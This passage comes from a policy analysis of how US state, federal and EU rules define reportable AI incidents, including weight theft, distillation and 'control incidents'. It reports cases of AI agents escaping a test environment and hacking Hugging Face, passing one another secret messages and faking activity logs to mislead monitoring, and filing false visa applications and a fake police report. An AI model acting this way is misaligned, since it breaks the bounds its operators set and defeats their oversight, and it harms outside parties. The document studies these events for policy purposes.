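| | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 1, 2027) | Essentially the same four | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Essentially the same four | 72 hours |
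| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 (for companies that sign) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
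| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of weights, whether by a person or by the model itself | 5 days |
| | Death of a person | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance, October 2026 (voluntary) | "Control incident": an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight | Voluntary sharing, after any report the law requires |
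| White House task force statement, October 2026 | Any safety breach | Immediately; no stated penalty |

### California's four triggers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

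Two of the four triggers depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

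According to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis of the bill, the term also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The American Petroleum Institute likewise leaves lost business out of the direct cost of a fire.

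On the most natural reading, a chatbot that helped someone poison ten people would not meet the definition, because ten deaths fall short of the catastrophe the law describes. The triggers for stolen weights and loss of control require only one bodily injury, much as one lost workday is enough at a refinery. These triggers are still narrow, because the theft or loss of control must cause the injury. A developer that discovers a theft in March, with nobody hurt, has nothing to report under this heading. If someone uses the stolen model to injure a person the following year, and investigators trace the injury back to the theft, the 15-day reporting period begins then.

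The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer has discovered a critical safety incident and that incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Fischer and Presta, in an article discussed below, describe the rule less exactly, as covering any accident that poses such a risk. Stolen weights or loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if somebody has already been hurt, so in those cases a report under the rule can only warn the authorities about later victims.

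The deception trigger covers a model that tricks its developer to weaken the developer's controls. It requires no injury, and it is the only one of the four triggers in which California treats the failure of a barrier as serious in itself. It also has the vaguest wording, since someone must judge whether the deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

According to Mayer Brown, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. The first is due in 2027. The totals would show whether the industry is improving if enough events qualified as critical safety incidents. If none qualify, a year of thefts and escapes that hurt nobody would look the same in the report as a safe year.

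Besides reporting incidents, large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are closer to the industrial standard's Tier 4 than to its Tier 1, and a developer can write one without disclosing any particular event.

### How the definitions moved toward actual harm

Earlier bills in both California and New York would have covered more. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which listed events that a developer would have to report within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Newsom vetoed it that September. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, it used a nearly identical list. A "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm, meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage,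 or one of the following events if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm:

- a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape of the weights;
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of the model.

This list nearly matches the four candidates for a Tier 1 class. It covers stolen weights, accidental release, some forms of misuse, and agents acting on their own, and it includes events that have hurt no one. New York's legislators counted unauthorized access to weights as possible evidence of danger, while California's final text counts it only once it has injured someone.

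California's lawmakers moved away from this approach while drafting SB 53. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, they weakened a provision on hacking so that companies would have to report it only if it caused physical harm, while New York's bill still required reports when there was only a potential for serious harm. They also cut the maximum fine for the worst events from $10 million to $1 million. Earlier, according to another California State Assembly analysis, committee amendments required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds and whether they could still shut a model down in a critical incident. Exceeding a threshold is not a release, so it would not belong in a Tier 1 count, but knowing about it can help a regulator judge a later release.

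New York then brought its law closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), write that New York's act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as SB 53 but shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York kept the shorter deadline from its 2025 bill but dropped the bill's broader list of events, so the deadline doesn't apply to events outside the narrower definition.

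This convergence helps a common standard because a developer in 2027 can classify an event once for all three states, and staff are more likely to agree about a death than about an increase in risk. But the common definition leaves out most events that could serve as warnings.

### Europe's definition and the Code that extends it

The EU AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, but it accepts more kinds. An incident qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to one person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, or an infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights. The list has no threshold comparable to California's $1 billion or 50 casualties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track these incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises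 such models.

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and companies that choose to sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires incidents to be reported "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the Code sets a deadline in days for each kind of incident. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act does not list. These explicitly include exfiltration of model weights, so a signatory that discovers its weights were stolen must report the theft within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The same rule applies when a model exfiltrates itself.

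This comes closer than anything else in these laws and codes to the logic of API RP 754, for three reasons. The breach itself triggers the report, as a release does in the chemical industry. A signatory must report if it thinks its model was reasonably likely to have been involved, even if it hasn't proved causation. And the deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it cannot wait until it has finished investigating. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

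The Code's deadlines make more sense as a measure of how soon outsiders need to act than as a ranking of severity. A death has a 10-day deadline and a cybersecurity breach a 5-day one, but hardly anyone would say the breach is worse. An attack on a power grid may be spreading, and stolen weights may be on their way to a buyer, while a regulator who learns of a death a few days late may have lost little chance to prevent it. A Tier 1 class that used the deadlines as severity levels would rank a cybersecurity breach above a death, which the deadlines were not meant to do.

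The Code mentions near misses only among the patterns a company should describe when it reports an actual incident, so the AI Office would not learn of a near miss through these reports unless it was connected to an incident.

### The federal "control incident"

On October 16, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint document on agent incidents titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, according to the NSA's list of guidance. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the term President Trump has ordered the executive branch to use for AI.

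According to National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the task's scope or maintain human oversight. Those policies can be explicit or implicit. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

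In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into someone else's network causes both at once. In the agencies' examples, an agent could also move a robot arm or other physical actuator, make a financial transaction, or contact outside parties without authorization, or it could exploit a weakness created by a person's mistake.

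"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action, so the criterion is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants, for instance hidden in a web page, to make an agent follow the attacker's orders. If an agent leaks files because of a prompt injection, the agencies treat the leak as instructed. They also treat an action as instructed if it results from a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in the model.

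The distinction is useful to a developer that wants to learn why its models misbehave, because an agent that was tricked needs a different fix from one that exceeded its task on its own. But it makes events harder to count, because two events with identical consequences can be classified differently, and the developer cannot classify either until it has worked out the cause. In the chemical industry, the cause of a leak, such as corrosion or sabotage, does not affect whether it counts as Tier 1.

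The co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticizes the same exclusion from the victims' side in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (December 2026). He argues that the definition omits hijacked agents, which companies that use agents may well have to deal with. He adds that the document is aimed mainly at organizations training or evaluating highly capable agents, while none of the outside organizations on his list of victims was doing either when an agent reached it. His company has an interest in selling to those victims, but the gap he describes follows from the definition. The agencies do offer victims some help. According to National Law Review, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders.

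The definition also omits two of the four candidates for a Tier 1 class, and part of a third. It covers only agents acting uninstructed, so it excludes a spy stealing weights, a manager releasing a model too early, and a chatbot answering a user's dangerous question. But for the events it does cover, the definition of a control incident is broader than anything in state law. It does not require injury, financial loss or catastrophic risk, and the agencies wrote it with training and evaluation in mind.

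Which events count therefore depends largely on the meaning of "significant". An agent that reads one file outside its folder has gone beyond its scope, and a developer running millions of tasks could log many such cases. According to National Law Review, the preparations that the agencies recommend include severity scoring, and the scores could supply a cutoff if developers shared one scale.

The guidance is voluntary and is not presented as legal advice, but National Law Review expects courts and insurers to use it as a benchmark of reasonable conduct. It also expects the guidance's definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If so, the term "control incident" may come to matter more than some statutory terms because more companies would use it.

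### The Hugging Face breach in Sacramento and Brussels

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach was the first big test of these definitions, and officials in California and the EU handled it very differently.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026). A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

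Most of this follows from the statute. Loss of control and access to model weights qualify only if they result in death or injury, and nobody reported either. By every public account, the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Whether the deception trigger applies is less clear. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. But the statute's exception applies only to the deception trigger, and only where the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. A test of hacking skill does not obviously meet that condition.

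The agents did appear to deceive OpenAI. In late August, about two weeks after Snow spoke, the research nonprofit METR reported that they had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue from this finding that models had used deception to undermine monitoring, but would still have to show that this demonstrated a materially increased risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The state's conclusion is easier to defend on that point. The dispute would be about forecasting a catastrophe, a judgment people don't have to make after an accident under the chemical industry's thresholds.

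In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They also doubt that the law required OpenAI to notify it. The breach caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably caused no serious harm to property or infringement of fundamental rights, so it may fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

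The Code, by contrast, favors reporting. A successful cyberattack by a company's own model is hard to describe as anything but a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would sign the Code. A company that had accepted the Code therefore probably had to report the breach, while it is doubtful that one that had not accepted it did. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the same act by one of its agents.

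California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company had run dangerous models in a flawed test environment without adequate safeguards. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order changing OpenAI's practices, and that Bonta accused the company of failing to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents. The state is suing under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim requires a critical safety incident to have occurred. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand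 its models' behavior.

The state's emergency office and its attorney general did not contradict each other, because they were answering different questions. But an event serious enough for the state to sue over never entered the state's register of serious events, which reflects poorly on the register.

### The case against narrow triggers, and for them

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organization GovAI, uses the breach to argue for changing the rules. Kara observes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, Kara concludes that these laws have important gaps.

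Two of Kara's seven recommendations would change which events count. He wants legislators to add near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The others call for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent, and rules on which data developers must preserve. They also call for developers to plan and complete repairs and share lessons across the industry, and for regulators to pilot safe harbors, which would shield companies that report early and candidly.

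Independent investigation is needed wherever the line falls. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face breach, but only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it investigated and repaired the failure. Kara credits the voluntary investigations with concrete lessons but faults their limited scope. The EU does not require an independent investigation either, so its wider definition would not have ensured one.

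Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the bar in the three state laws, and that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report one. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer without authorization, so it fits poorly when an agent acts without any person intending it. They conclude that, for the most part, companies bear no responsibility. The industrial rule on the responsible party would determine who records such an event regardless of intent, but it would not determine who pays.

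Newsom's office defended the narrower law, SB 53, by telling Mission Local that it was designed to be updated as threats change, which implies that its triggers may need to widen. Eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that its concerns were "hypothetical". After the breach, two of them, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level. That is not an argument for narrow triggers, since a federal law could have wide ones.

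A better defense is that an emergency office should not have to read about every security lapse at an AI company. That is true of jailbreaks, which are too common to report one by one, but the numbers do not yet support it for agents that break out. Mitiga's co-founder counted about 30 accounts from four labs between July and October 2026 and put the likely total above 80. Bonta, using his own criteria, spoke of 80 known incidents. An office could read 80 reports a year. Better detection would raise the figure, perhaps steeply, and a lawmaker might reasonably want a severity threshold before then, but a threshold of death or injury excludes all of these incidents.

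The strongest argument for requiring harm is that outsiders can verify it, for example from a death certificate. A company that can be fined for not reporting should know in advance what it must report, and "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", in New York's 2025 text, gives much less guidance than a harm requirement does. Any replacement for that requirement therefore needs to be equally easy to check. The five-day class in the EU Code partly meets this standard, because whether a copy of the weights left the developer's control is a factual question, but whether a cyberattack was "serious" is harder to check.

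Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because the bill's list of incidents included models acting on their own and critical failures of controls. However, Wiener was running for Congress at the time and defending his own bill. The bill would also have required that the breach had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed.

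OpenAI has asked for wider coverage, although its leaders opposed SB 1047. In August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed that developers be required to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits both conditions. The proposal would not cover an agent that deceives strangers or files false forms without breaking into anything, as happened in several of the year's incidents.

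### When the clock starts

Every deadline in the table measured in days starts at discovery or awareness, which often came late in 2026. According to the Mitiga co-founder, a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18 went undetected for 72 days. Counted from discovery, a 24-hour deadline would have expired on September 29 and a 15-day deadline on October 13. The co-founder also says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent breached the country's Medicare statistics portal.

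Some of that delay came after discovery. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The Code's sequence of initial, interim and final reports would address delays after discovery, but a shorter deadline for the first report would not reduce the 72 days before anyone noticed.

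The rules don't fully settle when an incident counts as discovered. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and it identified the Hugging Face breach in July. A company could argue that it discovered an incident only when it understood what had happened, and a regulator could argue that the first warning was enough. The EU Code leaves less room for this dispute because its reporting deadline runs from awareness of the model's involvement, and it accepts reasonable suspicion. The chemical industry has a similar problem when nobody knows how long a tank has been leaking, and CCPS resolves it with an assumption that the company must apply consistently.

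### Demands from Washington

In October 2026 the White House went further than its agencies' voluntary guidance, though without new legal force. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had submitted fictitious visa applications through the State Department's website and sent the false murder report to the Philadelphia police. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that officials had processed none of the applications and that no government system had been breached.

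The task force responded that every company developing AI must report safety breaches immediately and repair the harm. It told Anthropic to be fully transparent with everyone affected and with the public, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports, but it did not specify a penalty. The task force's trigger for reporting, any safety breach, is the broadest and least defined in the table, so it would be hard to use for counting events. Still, the response shows that officials can regard an event as a national security matter even when nobody is hurt and no computer is broken into.

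According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton said on October 17 that the task force was considering mandatory reporting and gave the visa applications as his example. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 of them, all incomplete, during tests between May and August. Clayton also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its maker: "If your product does that, you are responsible." This is close to the industrial rule on the responsible party, though he was speaking about liability, and on a television program rather than in a regulation. The task force has until February 1, 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations.

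NIST is moving more slowly. It plans to revise its main guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, and is considering two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (November 2026). Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Misuse is the notable addition because the control-incident definition doesn't cover a model that does what a malicious user asks.

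## Does a theft or leak of model weights count before anyone is harmed?

Under California's SB 53, stolen model weights count only after someone has been hurt, while companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must report the theft itself. Which approach a Tier 1 standard should take depends on how much danger a theft creates on the day it happens, and that varies widely between models.

### The case for counting a theft at once

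When customers use a model over the internet, its developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. If a thief runs a copy on private computers, the developer permanently loses all of these options for that copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the same loss for weights that a company publishes on purpose. A stolen model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can often reverse that training easily. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on downloadable models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

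In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could detect this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. According to CBS News, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and probably would not have known what they were doing.

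A rule that requires an injury would also classify many thefts late or never. Investigators would first have to work out that an AI model had helped the attacker, which model it was, and that the attacker was running a stolen copy. The chemical industry's threshold quantities avoid this problem, because a large enough release counts even if it hurts nobody.

### The case against counting every theft

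Some weights are barely worth stealing because stronger models are free to download. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on this index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, scores about 141, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores about 152.

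If every theft of model weights were a Tier 1 event, losing an old or experimental model would count the same as losing a flagship. The chemical standard avoids this problem by setting higher thresholds for less dangerous materials.

The theft of a worthless model can still reveal a serious security weakness. If the developer kept its old and new models behind the same controls, an intruder who took an old one might have taken the newest. For much the same reason, CCPS counts a spill even when a dike catches it. This is a good reason to record such thefts, but a lower tier would be enough.

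The best-known leak of model weights is an example. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta about the risk that criminals would use the model for fraud and malware. In July Meta let the public download a stronger successor, Llama 2.

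The LLaMA leak was a complete and irreversible loss of containment. But the model was well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month, and Meta soon released a better model for free. Nobody has publicly traced a death or serious injury to the leak, so it would not have counted under California's test. A test that counted every leak would have put it in Tier 1, but Tier 2 seems about right.

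### The threat model, and what has happened so far

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five classes of attacker who might steal weights and defines a security level for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching class and every class below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
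| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading institutions, such as state intelligence services | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

Developers have used similar categories. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 standard, stricter safeguards that its framework requires for models above certain capability thresholds. The standard's security measures were meant to protect the weights against what Anthropic called "non-state threat actors", a term that excludes government hackers.

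The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government, and OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

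If the assessments are right, the most likely successful thief is one the safeguards were not built to stop. The developer could then say that its security had worked as designed. The theft would still be a release, just as a leak's tier in the chemical industry does not depend on its cause. RAND's levels describe how strong the barrier is before anything happens, so they are closer to Tier 4 than to Tier 1. A theft should not be classed as less serious because of the company's level, since the companies with the weakest protection would benefit most.

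Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Chinese companies have often trained their models on the answers of American ones, but that few cases are known in which a malicious actor stole the weights themselves. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but the charge, as Axios described it in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), concerned trade secrets in general, not weights.

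The scarcity of reported cases may reflect good security, poor detection or companies not disclosing thefts or leaks. In the autumn of 2026, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. His request suggests that existing reporting rules don't produce these figures.

### What would decide how serious a theft is

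Whether a theft or leak counts before anyone is harmed depends mostly on whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. But a thief might take a model before its developer has finished testing it. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it, because it could not rule out the need. By the same reasoning, a stolen model would count as above the threshold until tests showed otherwise.

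Developers choose their own thresholds, however, so the same theft might be Tier 1 at one company and Tier 2 at another.

The copy must also be usable. A thief who has an encrypted file without the key, or only a fragment of the weights, generally can't run the model. But the copy doesn't have to be perfect. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Compression makes a model somewhat less accurate but lets it run on cheaper computers, so it can make a leak more dangerous because more people can run the model. A copy saved partway through training may be even more dangerous if it has most of the final model's ability but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

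An encrypted copy of the weights can become usable later. The US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened existing encryption, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema notes that foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted data, hoping to read it one day. A developer that loses an encrypted file could record a lesser event and reclassify it if the thief got the key, though by then the model might be too old to matter.

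It is harder to say how much the thief's identity should count. In his letters, Khanna distinguished theft by a hostile non-state group, which might endanger all of humanity, from theft by China, which might erase the US lead in AI. A Tier 1 class exists to count hazards like the first. The second is a loss of competitive position, and the chemical standard excludes lost business from its damage figures.

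Thefts and leaks are hard to rank by who obtains the weights. A public leak gives the most people access, including people with no other way to get the model, but defenders get it too, and everyone knows it is out. A secret theft gives one group an advantage that nobody else can see. A large model also needs expensive computers, so a state could make full use of a copy that would be useless to a lone hobbyist. The developer often won't know who the thief was, either. It would be safer to classify the event regardless of who has the weights, and to base part of the severity score on whether the copy is public, which anyone can check.

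The last factor is certainty. A developer may find its weights on a public website, which proves they leaked, or may find only that an intruder reached the server and that the records for that week are missing. If uncertain events were left off the list, companies with poor records would have the best results. CCPS lets companies choose their assumptions when the start of a spill is unknown, but that would be too generous here, because a company could consistently assume that no weights had left.

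A stricter rule would presume that the weights were copied whenever an intruder could have taken them and the records cannot rule it out. The list would then include some thefts that never happened, and a false report of a stolen model could seriously harm a company. Listing suspected and confirmed thefts separately, and moving entries between the lists as evidence arrived, could reduce this unfairness. If the records show that an attempt failed, it would belong in Tier 3 with the other challenges to safety systems.

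### How quickly the extra danger fades

A stolen model adds less danger once anyone can download one just as good. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. The first closed model in Epoch's table to exceed that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

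A rough measure of the extra danger follows from this:

months of extra danger = lag of open models − months since the stolen model's release

The lag is longer for cyber abilities. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months on October 16, 2026, in *Open-weight models*. The table applies both estimates to an imaginary flagship model, assuming the lag stays constant.

| When the thief takes the model | Extra danger, general ability | Extra danger, cyber ability |
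|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 months | 8 to 9 months |
| On release day | 4 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 3 to 4 months |
| Eight months after release | None | None |

The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. While only a closed model has a new ability to attack software, people with access to it can find and repair flaws before the same ability spreads without safeguards. If the weights are stolen on release day, defenders lose that time.

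But the four-month figure is an average over many ordinary skills, and it may be too short even for those. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also concedes that the outside companies hosting open models for the private tests may run them badly, which would inflate the measured gap.

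AISI tested cyber abilities directly and found that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws and reverse engineering, as the most cyber-capable closed models released four months before it. On a simulated corporate network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. Together, the results give a lag of four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

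AISI warns against projecting this lag forward. It was measured before April 2026, when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, so it cannot be used to predict when open models will match them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anyone who stole Mythos Preview in April might therefore have kept an advantage well beyond seven months.

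These figures cover only cyber abilities, and AISI says its results support no inference about other abilities. How quickly open models catch up on help with biological weapons, for example, is still unknown. Open developers might also keep their most dangerous models private, in which case the extra danger from a theft would not fade on this schedule.

When the extra danger from a theft falls to zero, the stolen model is no safer. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A thief with a closed model of the same strength could do as much damage as before, but anyone else could do the same damage with the open model.

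A standard could use the lag between closed and open models to keep old models out of Tier 1. It should not use that lag to downgrade a theft afterward, because the thief had an advantage until open models caught up. The standard would have to compare the stolen model with the best open model available on the day of the theft, and test both on the dangerous ability in question, not on general skill.

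### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also copy much of a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the model a very large number of requests and trains its own model on the replies. The result is a different model with some of the original's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is over distilling a rival's model without permission.

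US officials treat such copying as theft. In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had used billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) across millions of exchanges, CyberScoop reports. The advisory lists the US models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

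As with stolen weights, the original developer cannot recall a distilled copy or monitor its use. According to Axios, White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation can also strip away guardrails. But each reply used to train the copy passed through the original model's safeguards. If those safeguards withheld dangerous answers, the copy would have had little chance to learn from them. Kimi K3's weakness at attacking software fits this explanation, and The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may be the reason. Moonshot may instead have had less computing power or different priorities.

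A distillation campaign is a slow leak through many small exchanges, like the natural gas valve that leaked for six months at a rate below the hourly Tier 1 threshold. For distillation, the total matters more than the rate, because the model's answers accumulate in the copier's training data instead of dispersing as gas does.

A workable rule would put unauthorized distillation in Tier 2 and raise it to Tier 1 if the copy has an ability that the original's safeguards were meant to withhold. Outsiders can check for the ability when the copier publishes its model, as Moonshot and Z.AI have done, but would find it much harder to show that the ability came from distillation rather than the copier's own work.

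How long stolen weights stay dangerous depends partly on how quickly open models catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That is a political body's judgment, and nobody has published a reliable measure of the share. If it is broadly right, the open models that make a theft seem less dangerous owe some of their strength to earlier copying. Successful action against distillation would then mean that open models took longer to catch up with a stolen flagship model.

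## When does an unauthorized or premature deployment count?

A thief who copies model weights takes a file, but a deployment can go wrong while the file stays where it belongs. What changes is who can use the model and under what conditions. The phrase "unauthorized or premature deployment" covers four such events:

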